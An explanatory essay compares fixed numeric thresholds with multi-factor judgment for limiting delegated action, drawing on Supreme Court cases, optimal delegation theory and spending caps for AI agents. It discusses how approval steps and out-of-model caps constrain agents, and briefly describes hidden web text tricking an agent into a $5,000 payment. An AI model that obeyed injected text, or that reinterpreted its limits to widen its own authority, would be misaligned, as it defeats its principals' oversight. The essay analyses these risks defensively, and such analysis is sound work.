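# Bright-line thresholds and multi-factor judgment for deciding when an action is too large

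## What a size limit on delegated action is

In delegation, one party (the principal) gives another (the delegate) the authority to act on its behalf. Congress is a principal when it passes a statute for a federal agency to carry out, and so are shareholders when managers run their company day to day. More recently, the delegate may be an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to take actions for a user, such as placing orders or sending messages, often without a person looking at each one.

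Principals mostly give general instructions, because nobody can list in advance everything a job will require. An office manager who asks an assistant to keep the supply cupboard full does not specify which pens to buy. But a general instruction may cover far more than the principal had in mind. One remedy is a size limit, which is any test that makes an action need specific permission because of its magnitude. The general instruction is enough authority for actions below the limit, but for anything above it, the delegate must ask the principal or show that the principal has already agreed to that particular action.

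A size limit determines who decides on an action, whether or not the action is a good idea. It differs from a ban on a kind of action, such as "never sign a lease", which applies to leases of any size.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers sort commands into two forms. In one, called a rule or bright line, the person giving the command fixes its content before anyone acts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they drove faster than that. "No purchase above $500" is a rule of the same form.

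A standard is a command whose content someone works out case by case. "Drive at a reasonable speed" and "no unreasonably large purchase" are both standards. The delegate has to guess what the words require, and a judge or supervisor may later disagree. Applying a standard usually takes multi-factor judgment, which means weighing several considerations, none of which is decisive alone. For an office purchase, these might include the price, whether the seller takes returns, how unusual the item is, and whether the purchase would surprise the manager.

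*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is decided before or after people act, and treats a law's complexity as a separate matter. A purchasing policy with a different dollar cap for each of forty categories of goods is complicated, but it is still a rule because the caps are set in advance. The instruction "Be sensible" is a standard, even though it is short, because someone has to decide afterward whether an action was sensible.

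### The four pieces

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card, tells it to "keep the office supplied", and sets a limit of $500. Mercury, which provides banking services to businesses, now issues such cards to agents, each with its own spending limits and audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. The dollar amount is only one of four things the agent needs to know to apply the limit.

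One part of a size limit is the quantity it measures, which is usually money but can also be people, days or percentage points. A US statute on temporary import surcharges caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days, as Chief Justice Roberts noted in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about presidential tariffs. A limit in dollars can still be ambiguous, because it may refer to the sum that leaves the account today, the sum the company has promised to pay over time, or the sum it stands to lose if things go wrong. For example, an agent that deletes the customer database spends nothing but could cause a large loss.

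The agent also needs to know what counts as one action. *x402 agent spending controls*, from Fireblocks, a company that runs payment systems for digital currencies, describes two kinds of cap that customers can set. A per-transaction cap applies to each payment separately and might be as low as one dollar. A per-period cap applies to everything the agent spends in an hour or a day. With only a per-transaction cap, an agent could empty an account one dollar at a time. *Give your agent a wallet you control*, from Stripe's digital wallet Link, presents the same choice to individuals. A user can approve the amount of each purchase, or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent, which in effect treats the whole budget as one action.

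A size limit also has a mark, the point at which an action becomes too large. The mark may be a number, like $500, or a comparison, like "more than twice the usual order". It may also be a word such as "excessive" or "vast", in which case someone has to judge whether the word applies.

Finally, a size limit needs a rule for what happens when an action exceeds it. The system may refuse the action or hold it for a person's approval. Fireblocks rejects any payment request above the per-transaction cap, but it also lets customers name a person who must approve high-value payments, so a large payment can wait for a decision instead of failing. Under the arrangements Stripe announced in *Giving agents the ability to pay* (April 2026), a person had to review every request before the agent received the means to pay. That amounts to a limit of zero dollars, and Stripe said it planned to let people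 set higher limits.

The difficulty of getting approval affects how low a sensible principal will set the limit. A low limit is little burden if approval takes one tap on a phone, at least while requests are few, but it will stop much of what the delegate does if approval takes an Act of Congress.

### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine is a size limit that the US Supreme Court applies when deciding how much power a statute gives an agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has rejected an agency's claim of authority when the claim concerns an issue of "vast 'economic and political significance'" and Congress has not clearly given the agency power over that issue. The best-known application is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate power plants by the "best system of emission reduction",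 and the agency read those words as allowing a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that a step of that size required "clear congressional authorization", not merely a plausible reading of the statute. Levin (2024), in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, shows that the doctrine grew stricter, from treating the size of the question as a reason not to defer to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute in the earliest cases to treating it as a reason to presume that the agency lacked the power by 2022.

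No number defines "vast". The phrase comes from *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) and, as Levin points out, leaves open how vast an effect has to be. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts listed $430 billion in an earlier case on student debt, nearly $50 billion in one on evictions, and "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in *West Virginia*. Only two other justices joined that passage, and Roberts gave no figure below which a question stops being major. The executive branch does have thresholds for classing regulations as "economically significant", and *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Lam, 2024) reviews them alongside the economic facts of the court cases. Money may not be the only measure, since the *West Virginia* opinion counts among its precedents a case on assisted suicide, which nobody would call economically vast. What counts as one action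 is also unsettled. The opinion refers to the breadth of the authority that an agency asserts, so a modest use of a sweeping power might qualify. Lower courts have had to work without answers to these questions, and *Elephants in Mouseholes* (Ritter, 2024) examines how they decide what is "major" and what is "clear".

### The approval step of an AI agent

An AI agent works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as a call to a payment program, receives the result, and chooses the next action. An approval step interrupts that loop. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, find that the major platforms share a basic design: the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information about it, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets the reviewer edit the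 proposed action as well as approve or reject it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, suggests four triggers for the pause: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, behaviour that is atypical for the agent, and boundaries that users set for themselves. Some of these concern the kind of action more than its size, since a permanent deletion is irreversible whether it removes one file or a million. Others include size limits, such as a user's requirement that they approve purchases above a certain amount. IMDA also advises organisations to build the approval requirement into the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt, the text that tells it what to do.

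### Absolute and relative limits

A size limit can be a rule or a standard, and either can use an absolute or a relative mark. An absolute mark is the same for every delegate, while a relative mark changes with a baseline, which is the ordinary scale of action to which a new action is compared. People who argue about size limits often confuse the choice between a rule and a standard with the choice between an absolute and a relative mark.

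| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | $100 million | 25% of a company's assets |
| **Standard** | "vast significance" | "substantially all assets" |

A limit of $100 million is the same for a small firm and a giant one. A limit of 25% of assets is just as much a rule, since anyone with the accounts can calculate it beforehand, but it comes to $10 million for a company with assets of $40 million and $10 billion for one with assets of $40 billion. Corporate law uses the phrase "substantially all assets" for sales that need a shareholder vote. This limit is relative, because it depends on what the company owns, and it is a standard, because someone still has to judge how much is "substantially all". "Vast significance" does not quite fit its cell. It is relative to the nation's economy and politics, but the justices also compare the action with the agency's own past by looking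 at whether it has ever claimed such a power before.

The limits on AI agents fall into the same four cells. A $500 cap is an absolute rule. IMDA gives a delivery route twice the median distance as an example of atypical behaviour, and requiring an agent to stop for every such route would be a relative rule. Without further definition, "high-stakes" is an absolute standard and "atypical" is a relative one.

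The distinction matters because people easily mistake a complaint about one choice for a complaint about the other. A manager who finds a $500 limit absurdly low for a large firm is objecting to an absolute mark. Setting the limit as a percentage of the firm's budget would meet that complaint, and the limit would still be a rule. If the agent instead keeps stopping for harmless orders and never stops for risky ones, a percentage may not fix the problem. The manager may need to measure some other quantity or let the agent use judgment.

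### Four orders

The agent with the company card will serve as the running example from here on. Its instruction is to "keep the office supplied". It usually spends about $200 an order, and its limit is $500. The company has said nothing about whether the limit applies to a single payment, a whole contract or a week's spending. The agent is considering one of these:

- (a) An order of the usual paper for $520. The price is $20 over the limit and 2.6 times the usual order. Nothing else about the purchase is out of the ordinary.
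- (b) A three-year contract at $90 a month, with no right to cancel. Each payment is less than half the usual order. Over 36 months the payments come to $3,240, and the company owes all of it from the day the agent agrees.
- (c) Twelve orders of $480 each within one week. Every order is under the limit. Together they come to $5,760, nearly 29 times what the agent usually spends on an order.
- (d) The same $520 order of paper as in (a), with the same $500 limit, except that the agent works for a hospital that usually spends $40,000 a week on supplies. The order is 1.3% of an ordinary week's spending.

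## The case for a fixed number

People who favour a fixed number admit that it will sometimes give the wrong answer. They argue that judging each action individually is worse, because it takes time and effort and lets the delegate decide the limits of its own authority. Lawyers and economists developed this position separately, and engineers who build payment systems for AI agents have another reason to hold it.

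### Rules that bind the judge

The best-known legal statement of the argument for rules is *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), by Antonin Scalia, then a Supreme Court justice. In it, Scalia contrasts a court that announces a general rule to govern later cases with one that weighs the facts "on balance" and leaves the next case open. He granted that weighing the facts can come closer to perfect justice, since every generalisation fits some cases badly, but he thought lawyers valued perfection too highly and thought too little about what they give up for it.

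Multi-factor judgment sacrifices equal treatment and predictability. Scalia observed that children will accept a ban on television unless it spares a brother or sister. Similarly, a person who loses a lawsuit like one that someone else won is unlikely to be satisfied on hearing that the earlier case had nine factors and this one has "nine plus one". People also need to know what the law requires before they act, and Scalia thought that even a bad rule is sometimes better than none.

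He also argued that rules restrain the people who make them. A judge who announces a rule has to apply it in the next case, even if the result is unwelcome, while a judge who decided "on balance" can weigh the factors differently next time. Critics can show that a judge has broken a rule, but they will struggle to prove that two balancing decisions are inconsistent.

If an office's rule is "no unreasonably large purchases", a manager can scold one assistant for buying a $600 printer after letting another buy the same model, and neither assistant can prove that the manager was unfair. A $500 limit constrains the manager as well as the assistants, because both purchases clearly exceed it.

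The same criticism applies to the major questions doctrine, since it is hard to show that a court has been inconsistent about what is "vast". Yet the word comes from Scalia's own 2014 opinion in *Utility Air*. That opinion could be reconciled with his article, because he ends it by agreeing with Aristotle that personal judgment should govern only where general rules are too difficult to frame, and one could argue that the size of government action is such a matter.

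### Who decides what is too large

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, thought that lawyers often overstate the argument from predictability and was more interested in power. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) summarises the account of rules in his book *Playing by the Rules*. On this account, a rule starts as a generalisation that serves some purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but age is a crude guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive, because it stops some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive, because it allows some adults who drive badly.

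People can treat such a generalisation as a rule of thumb, and drop it whenever following it would not serve its purpose. Or they can treat it as a reason in itself, and follow it even then. Schauer calls a generalisation treated in the second way "entrenched", and for him only an entrenched generalisation is a rule. By this test, a $500 limit that an agent may ignore whenever a purchase looks sensible is advice rather than a rule.

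Entrenching a rule keeps the decision with the person who wrote it. In Schauer's example, a police officer may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour. The officer decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed is too fast. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" would decide both.

This matters more for size limits than for most rules, because a size limit marks where the delegate's authority ends. A delegate that can reinterpret the limit can extend its own authority. Schauer expects that officials who reconsider their own role in a particular case will usually favour more power for themselves, which is a reason to train them not to reconsider it.

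### When a rule is cheaper

Kaplow compared rules and standards by the effort they require. A rule usually takes more work to create, because someone has to decide its content in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what it requires, and a judge or supervisor then has to work it out again. People also follow a command more closely when they can easily learn what it requires.

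A simple version of the comparison needs three quantities. Let R be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, s the amount the rule saves each time someone applies it, and N the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper when

Ns > R.

Suppose a finance manager spends $1,200 worth of time studying past orders to set a limit of $500. Without the limit, someone would spend $6 worth of time on each order deciding whether it was reasonable. The limit covers its cost after 200 orders. An agent that places one order a week would take almost four years to place that many, but a company with a hundred such agents would take two weeks.

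The rule may also cause mistakes that judgment would have avoided, and their average cost per order must be subtracted from s. If the mistakes cost $2 per order, the net saving falls to $4 and the company needs 300 orders to break even. If they cost more than $6, the rule loses money regardless of the number of orders. The cases therefore need to be alike as well as frequent. One number may work well for many paper orders but poorly for a mixture of paper, software contracts and catering.

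Kaplow (1997) illustrates the point with chemical waste in *General Characteristics of Rules*. Many small dry cleaners have to dispose of the same fluids, and few of them could work out the dangers alone, so it makes sense for a regulator to settle the question once. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the regulator might do that work for a situation that never arises.

N is how often people act, which may be far more often than they end up in court. A clear rule can guide thousands of people who never have a dispute. Agencies have to consider whether a regulation is too large every time they plan a substantial one, so a numerical threshold may be worth writing even though the Supreme Court has decided few major questions cases. However, those cases concern matters as different as evictions, student debt and power plants, and that variety counts against a single number.

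Kaplow also argues that rules can be more finely tuned than standards, contrary to a common assumption. A standard lets in every consideration, but judges don't have unlimited time to weigh them all. A tax code draws many more distinctions than a jury would if asked to name a fair tax. Even when a judge does draw fine distinctions, they affect behaviour only if people can predict them. A manager who finds a single $500 limit too crude can therefore set a cap for each category of goods instead of turning to a standard.

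The calculation is harder than the formula suggests. Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, lists what a legislature would need to estimate, including the chance of harm, the price of legal advice and the cost of enforcement. A legislature would have to study all this before it could make the comparison, and by then it would probably know enough to write the rule. Posner adds that real legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. A company that runs purchasing agents is in a better position, because it can get N from its payment records and roughly estimate s from the time its staff spend on approvals. The cost of mistakes is much harder to estimate, and as the example shows, it can reverse the answer.

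### The best cap for a biased delegate

Economists have a separate argument for caps, which applies even when writing and enforcing a rule cost nothing. It comes from optimal delegation theory, which began with work by Bengt Holmström in 1977. The theory deals with a delegate that knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different, when the principal cannot use payments to correct the delegate's incentives. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal can only commit to a set of permitted actions and let the delegate pick the one it prefers. A larger set lets the delegate use more of its knowledge but also gives it more room to act on its bias.

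In the standard example, the right action, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the delegate takes action a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The delegate sees θ but always wants θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal knows b but cannot see θ.

Multiplying by 1,000 turns this into an office budget, where the right amount to spend is anywhere from nothing to $1,000. With b = 0.2, the agent always wants to spend $200 too much. Without a cap, it does, and the loss is always b², or 0.040. If the principal gives the agent no discretion, the principal's best choice is to spend $500 on every order. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which is higher than the loss from letting the biased agent decide.

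Now suppose the principal sets a cap, c. The agent spends what it wants if that is below c, and otherwise spends c. The loss is b² whenever θ is below c − b, and (c − θ)² whenever θ is above it. Averaging over all values of θ gives an expected loss of

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The expected loss is smallest at c = 1 − b, where its slope, b² − (1 − c)², is zero. The loss at that cap is b² − (4/3)b³. For b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029.

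| Limit | Expected loss | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.040 | $200 |
| Cap of $800 | 0.029 | $171 |
| Cap of $600 | 0.040 | $200 |
| Cap of $500 | 0.056 | $237 |
| Always spend $500 | 0.083 | $289 |

The right cap is $800 because the agent runs into it whenever the right amount is above $600, and the right amount averages $800 across those cases. The agent then spends what the principal would have chosen knowing only that the agent wanted to spend more than that.

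The cap removes only about a quarter of the loss. It doesn't affect the 60% of orders where the right amount is below $600, and the agent still spends $200 too much on each of them. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) explains why the principal cannot do better with any other set of permitted actions. The principal loses at least b² whenever the delegate gets at least what it wants, so the principal can reduce the loss only by holding down the highest requests, and a single ceiling is the best way to do that.

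The table also shows that a cap can be too low. A cap of $600 is no better than no cap, and any lower cap is worse, because the agent cannot make the large purchases the office needs. As the bias b grows, the best cap falls. Once b reaches 0.5, the principal should ignore the agent and spend $500 every time.

### What the cap result assumes

The most important assumption is that the principal knows the direction of the agent's bias. Suppose the agent wants to spend $200 too little instead. It will never try to spend more than $800, so an $800 cap has no effect and the loss stays at 0.040. The principal needs a $200 floor. If the principal knows the size of the bias but not its direction, it can impose both the floor and the cap, and the loss will be 0.029 either way.

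Laussel and Long (2019) similarly conclude that a constitution should set both a floor and a cap on policy when voters do not fully know politicians' preferences. But Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that one cap for every type of delegate can still be best, even when the delegate's preferences are uncertain, if the principal's utility is sufficiently concave. This roughly means that large errors hurt the principal much more than small ones.

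It may not be obvious whether an AI agent is biased towards doing too much or too little. A spending cap will not catch an agent that orders too little paper or cancels a service the office needs. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use the same squared losses to study AI agents, and allow for a designer who knows neither the size nor the direction of the bias. One of their results favours a uniform limit. If more capable models are also more biased, the designer gains nothing by testing an agent and tailoring its permissions to the results, and does best by offering a single set of permitted actions.

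The result also depends on how likely each right action is. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example that can be put in office terms. The right amount is either $400 or $900, with equal chances, and the agent wants to spend $100 more than the right amount. If the principal allows only those two amounts, an agent that would like to spend $500 will pick $400, which is closer than $900, and an agent that would like to spend $1,000 will pick $900, so the principal gets the right amount every time. Under the best cap, $900, the agent can still spend $500 when $400 is right.

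Jia finds that a principal that knows only the average right action and wants to protect itself against the worst case should draw the cap at random and announce it before the agent acts. Jia acknowledges that legal caps are rarely set by an actual lottery.

The result also holds beyond the uniform case. Alonso and Matouschek show that a continuous range of permitted actions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) work out the exact conditions for a wider class of preferences and apply them to trade agreements, where governments know more about their own economies than their partners do.

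Congress has set limits of this kind on the president's power to cut tariffs. Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, start from the traditional view that presidents prefer lower tariffs than Congress does. Congress's limits therefore worked as floors, which kept a president from cutting tariffs too much. A 1934 statute let the president reduce tariffs by up to 50% in trade negotiations. In 1955 Congress allowed cuts of only 15% for most goods, and in 1974 it allowed 60%. So a legislature can set a numerical limit on executive power, at least when the power concerns something as easy to measure as a tariff and the legislature knows in which direction the executive is likely to go too far.

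Finally, the worked case covers a single decision, and most delegates make many. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that when a delegate has two decisions and a large bias on both, separate caps would leave it no discretion, and a limit on the total is better. Under a total limit, a delegate that wants more of everything can get more of one thing only by taking less of another, so it has a reason to use what it knows about which the principal needs more. This favours a weekly budget over a limit on each order.

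### Enforcing the cap outside the model

Economic models assume that the delegate cannot exceed the cap. That may be optimistic for a human employee, but engineers can make it true for an AI agent, because checking whether one number is larger than another does not require a language model.

With the payment controls that Fireblocks sells, the agent has no spending limit in its own code and never holds the cryptographic keys that release money. To make a payment, it has to ask Fireblocks for a signature, and Fireblocks signs only if the payment satisfies the customer's policy. If hidden text on a web page tricks the office agent into trying to pay $5,000 for toner, the software will refuse because the payment exceeds the $500 limit, no matter how many times the agent sends the request or what explanation it attaches. The check works equally well if an intruder has taken over the computer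 that runs the agent, or if the model is bad at following rules.

In case the policy itself is wrong, Fireblocks advises customers to keep only a small working balance in the agent's account, which limits the total the agent can lose. It also recommends that two people approve any change to the policy, so that nobody can quietly raise a limit. These precautions matter because the payments are irreversible.

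Ordinary software can enforce a fixed spending cap, but not a rule like "no unreasonably large purchase", which requires a person or another model to judge each request. If another model does the judging, a trick that fools the first model might also fool the second. This is a strong argument for a fixed cap on any agent that can spend money.

This does not show that the cap will stop the right things. The payment software processes the amount and destination of each payment. It cannot detect that a company paying $90 has just promised to make 35 more payments, and it is not involved when someone deletes a database. Fireblocks tells customers to combine caps with a list of approved recipients, which helps with payments to strangers but not with a bad contract from an approved supplier.

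### Wrong results as the price of a rule

The obvious objection to a fixed number is that it covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. Schauer mentions *United States v. Locke*, in which a badly drafted statute required filings before December 31. The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline. An agent with a $500 limit that has to stop for a $520 order is in much the same position.

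Schauer replies that having a rule means accepting some results like these. If people set a rule aside whenever it gave the wrong answer, they would be applying its purpose case by case, and they would hold the power the rule was meant to deny them. He does not claim that having a rule always justifies accepting such results. In his description of American law, judges generally follow a rule even when they think its result is somewhat wrong, but may set it aside for a very strong reason.

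The harm from a mistake depends on its kind. An over-inclusive size limit makes the delegate ask for approval it should not have needed, which is a minor problem where approval is quick. If the limit is under-inclusive, an action that needed approval can go ahead without it, and the principal bears whatever harm results. Under-inclusion is therefore the more serious problem for a company that can approve requests quickly. It tends to get worse as delegates learn to stay just below the limit, and either kind of mistake can become more common if nobody updates the number.

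Schauer also notes that one of the two mistakes is easier to correct than the other. A restaurant with a "no dogs" sign can let in a guide dog without seeming to claim much authority, but using the sign to keep out bears looks like making a new rule. The opposite is true for an agent with a spending limit. It would take authority the company withheld if it exempted a harmless $520 purchase, but not if it asked about a worrying $90 contract. The agent can therefore ask more often than its limit requires without weakening the rule, though each extra question takes some of the time the rule was meant to save.

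### The four orders under a $500 limit

A strict $500 limit gives these answers for the office agent:

- (a) The $520 order of paper needs approval. The purchase is harmless and the interruption achieves nothing, but this is the price that Schauer describes, and here it amounts to one short request.
- (b) The three-year contract passes if the limit applies to each $90 payment, and needs approval if it applies to the $3,240 total. A supporter of fixed numbers would choose the total and say so in advance.
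- (c) All twelve orders of $480 pass if the limit applies to each order, and the company spends $5,760 in a week without anyone approving it. A further cap of $1,000 a week would let the first two orders through and stop the third, which would bring the total to $1,440.
- (d) The hospital's agent must also ask about its $520 order, although the sum is trivial there. It may not raise the limit to suit its employer. The hospital should choose a better number, and it would soon find out that it needs one: to spend $40,000 a week in orders of $500 or less, the agent would have to place at least 80 of them.

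## The case for weighing several factors

A $500 limit stops a $520 order of paper at both a small office and a large hospital. People who prefer multi-factor judgment conclude that price is a poor measure of how large an action is. An action can also be large because it affects many people, because nobody has done anything like it before, or because nobody can undo it. Signing a $90 contract or deleting a customer database can be a large action in ways the price does not show.

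A supporter of rules can reply by adding more numerical limits. Suppose the company caps prices at $500, commitments at twelve months and new suppliers at one a month. An agent could still spend $480 on a nonrefundable eleven-month subscription from a new supplier and stay within every cap. The company could instead give each order points for its price, its length and whether the supplier is new, and require approval above a certain total. That might catch the subscription, but it is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, because the company sets the points before anyone acts.

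Size has several dimensions, which is a reason to reject a single-number threshold but not a more complicated rule. The case for judgment also depends on the claim that nobody can list all the relevant considerations in advance or decide how much each should count. The US Supreme Court has accepted versions of that claim when companies asked it for a sharper test.

### Merger talks and drug reports

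Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about a "material" fact, so someone has to decide whether a matter is important enough that managers may not mislead the owners about it. Limits on delegated authority raise a similar question.

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a manufacturer, Basic, that had denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks. It had been talking to Combustion Engineering, whose offer of $46 a share Basic's board endorsed in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic wanted a bright line under which merger talks would become material only when the two companies agreed in principle on price and structure. Like a numeric threshold, this test would have made a single fact, the agreement in principle, decisive.

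Supporters of the line argued that early merger talks often collapse, so news of them might mislead investors. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, replied that investors can understand that a merger is uncertain. Supporters also said that companies need secrecy while they negotiate. Blackmun thought that need might affect when a company has to disclose the talks, but not whether the talks would matter to an investor.

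Blackmun agreed that a bright line is easier to follow, but held that convenience did not justify ignoring the purpose of the securities laws. When a question depends on many facts, he wrote, a test that makes one of them always decisive must cover too many cases or too few. He also quoted an advisory committee's warning to the federal securities regulator that nobody could translate materiality "into a numerical formula".

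Basic's proposed bright line would have let a company lie about its negotiations until the deal was nearly done, so the wrong results would all have harmed investors. Scalia and Schauer would accept some wrong results for the sake of having a rule, but the case for accepting them is weaker when the party asking for the rule is the one that gains from them.

The Court instead told judges to balance the probability of a merger against its magnitude. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and direct negotiations are evidence of probability. Magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. No single factor short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient.

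The simplest way to balance an event's probability and its size is to multiply them, though the Court did not prescribe a formula. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 and a buyer might pay $46. A one-in-ten chance of that deal is worth about $1.60 a share, more than the 50 cents a share that a certain warehouse sale would add. Under a test that requires near-certainty, investors would learn about the warehouse sale, but the company could mislead them about the merger.

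In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a bright-line test based on statistical significance. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. Justice Sotomayor wrote that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so a reasonable investor might too. The Court still considered statistical significance relevant, and said the mere existence of reports would not be enough to make them material.

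The proposed threshold, statistical significance, also measured the wrong thing. It shows how surprising the reports would be if the drug were harmless, but not how serious the injury is or how much Matrixx depended on Zicam, which accounted for about 70% of the company's sales.

### Two demands that Congress supply a number

The Court has also refused to require numbers when Congress delegates power to an agency. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". An appeals court objected that this gave the agency no definite way to decide how much pollution was too much. Ozone and fine particles may do some harm at any concentration above zero, so there is no obvious safe level.

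In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld the statute. The Court had never required Congress to say exactly "how much" of a harm is too much, and it had already allowed laws that told officials to act on "excessive" profits or "imminent" hazards without giving a figure. Justice Scalia, who had argued for a law of rules twelve years earlier, wrote the opinion. The two positions are compatible, because the question in *Whitman* was whether Congress could let the agency draw the line. The EPA still had to choose a number for each pollutant, so the statute's general standard led to specific rules.

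*Whitman* did not allow every vague delegation. *The New Nondelegation* (Chen and Estreicher, 2024) describes the constitutional test as a sliding scale, on which Congress must limit an agency's discretion more tightly as the agency's power grows. The limit on delegation is therefore itself a matter of judgment.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned money that the Federal Communications Commission collects from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for groups such as poor and rural customers. The challengers said that Congress could not delegate the power to raise revenue without a numerical limit, such as a cap or a tax rate. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected this because, under their test, any cap would be enough, however high, and a limit expressed in words would always fail, however tightly it restrained the agency. The statute let the Commission raise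 what was "sufficient" for programmes that Congress had described, and Kagan read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling.

These two decisions support multi-factor judgment less than the securities cases do, because they establish only that the Constitution does not require Congress to choose a number. They do not settle whether choosing one would be wise. But Kagan's argument applies to any size limit. For example, a company that caps its office agent at $1 million has given it almost no guidance.

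### How the method works in major questions cases

Justice Gorsuch described the major questions doctrine as a two-step method in his concurrence in the Supreme Court case *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A court first decides whether the agency's action is major, and then whether Congress clearly authorised it.

Gorsuch finds three signs in the Court's earlier cases that an action may be major: it would settle a matter of great political significance, it would regulate a significant part of the economy or require billions of dollars in private spending, or it would intrude on an area that belongs to state law. He adds that the list may not be complete.

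The EPA's plan for power plants had all three features. Congress had often debated such measures and declined to pass them. Industry analysts expected the plan to raise consumers' electricity costs by more than $200 billion. States have traditionally regulated utilities. The assisted-suicide case counted as major because of the national debate about the practice.

For the second step, Gorsuch gives four clues to whether Congress really granted the power:

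- whether the agency relies on a central provision or an obscure one, and on specific or vague language
- whether the statute is old and aimed at a different problem
- how the agency has interpreted the statute in the past
- whether the action fits the agency's mission and expertise

The clues help a judge decide whether the principal has already given specific permission, not how large the action is. Similarly, an office agent that finds an order too large would check whether the manager had agreed to it.

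None of the clues decides a case alone. In his concurrence in *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch wrote that they are not "some exhaustive checklist" and that satisfying one does not guarantee success. He gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco, where an agency can be acting within its expertise and still lose because the statute has stood for decades without anyone reading it to grant that power. He also considered evidence beyond the four clues, including how Congress uses the word "regulate" in other statutes.

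Judgment also allows the approval required to become stricter as actions get larger. Gorsuch cites *Entick v. Carrington*, a 1765 English case about a minister's warrant to seize an author's papers. According to one report, Lord Camden said that the law should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". Under a single $500 limit, orders for $501 and $50,000 need the same kind of approval. A sensible assistant using judgment might buy a $600 printer with only vague approval but want written permission for a $50,000 order.

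### The two-part reading of *West Virginia*

Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) argue in *Major Questions* that the *West Virginia* majority set two requirements, not an open-ended list of factors. On their reading, the agency's action must have vast economic and political significance, but that alone is never enough. The context must also show that the agency is trying to transform its authority beyond what Congress could reasonably have meant to grant.

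The two-part reading differs from weighing because strength on one requirement cannot make up for weakness on the other. If judges weighed everything together, an enormous cost might make an action major even though the agency had done similar things for years. Under the two-part reading, an agency doing its usual work on a large scale would not trigger the doctrine.

The choice of test affects real disputes. *The Impact of West Virginia v. EPA on Challenges to FERC's Authority*, which deals with the federal regulator of electricity transmission (FERC), criticises Gorsuch for adding triggers that the majority left out. Seventeen states had already relied on one of these triggers, intrusion on state law, to argue that FERC's transmission proposals raised a major question.

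Both sides can cite the majority opinion. The majority emphasised that the EPA had claimed an "unheralded power" amounting to a "transformative expansion" of its authority, which fits the two-part reading. It also mentioned that the provision was obscure and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. Gorod and colleagues treat such facts as evidence for their second requirement, along with novelty, poor fit with the rest of the statute and lack of expertise. Their reading therefore narrows multi-factor judgment without removing it, because a judge still has to weigh several factors to decide whether a power has been transformed.

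### The same clues, different answers

The main objection to weighing factors is that two careful people can apply the same list and reach opposite results. In *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, Justice Kavanaugh's dissent used the four clues to argue that Congress had clearly authorised the president's tariffs. Justice Gorsuch accepted nearly all of Kavanaugh's description of the clues but disagreed with him about how three of the four applied.

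| Clue | Kavanaugh | Gorsuch |
|---|---|---|
| New power from an old statute? | No. President Nixon's 10% tariff of 1971 rested on the same words in an earlier law. | Yes. That was the only such use in 85 years. |
| Past interpretation | No administration had read the statute to exclude tariffs. | No president had used it to impose even a 1% duty on one product. |
| Fit with expertise | Good | Good |
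| Language | Clear enough, in a central provision of a major statute | Too general, since "regulate" could cover much of what a government does |

The two justices mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what it proved. Nixon's tariff is a precedent if past uses of the same words count, but it is nearly irrelevant if only uses of this statute do, and the list of clues does not settle which to count. Gorsuch accused the dissent of "a little grade inflation", but there is no standard against which anyone could check the dissent's assessment.

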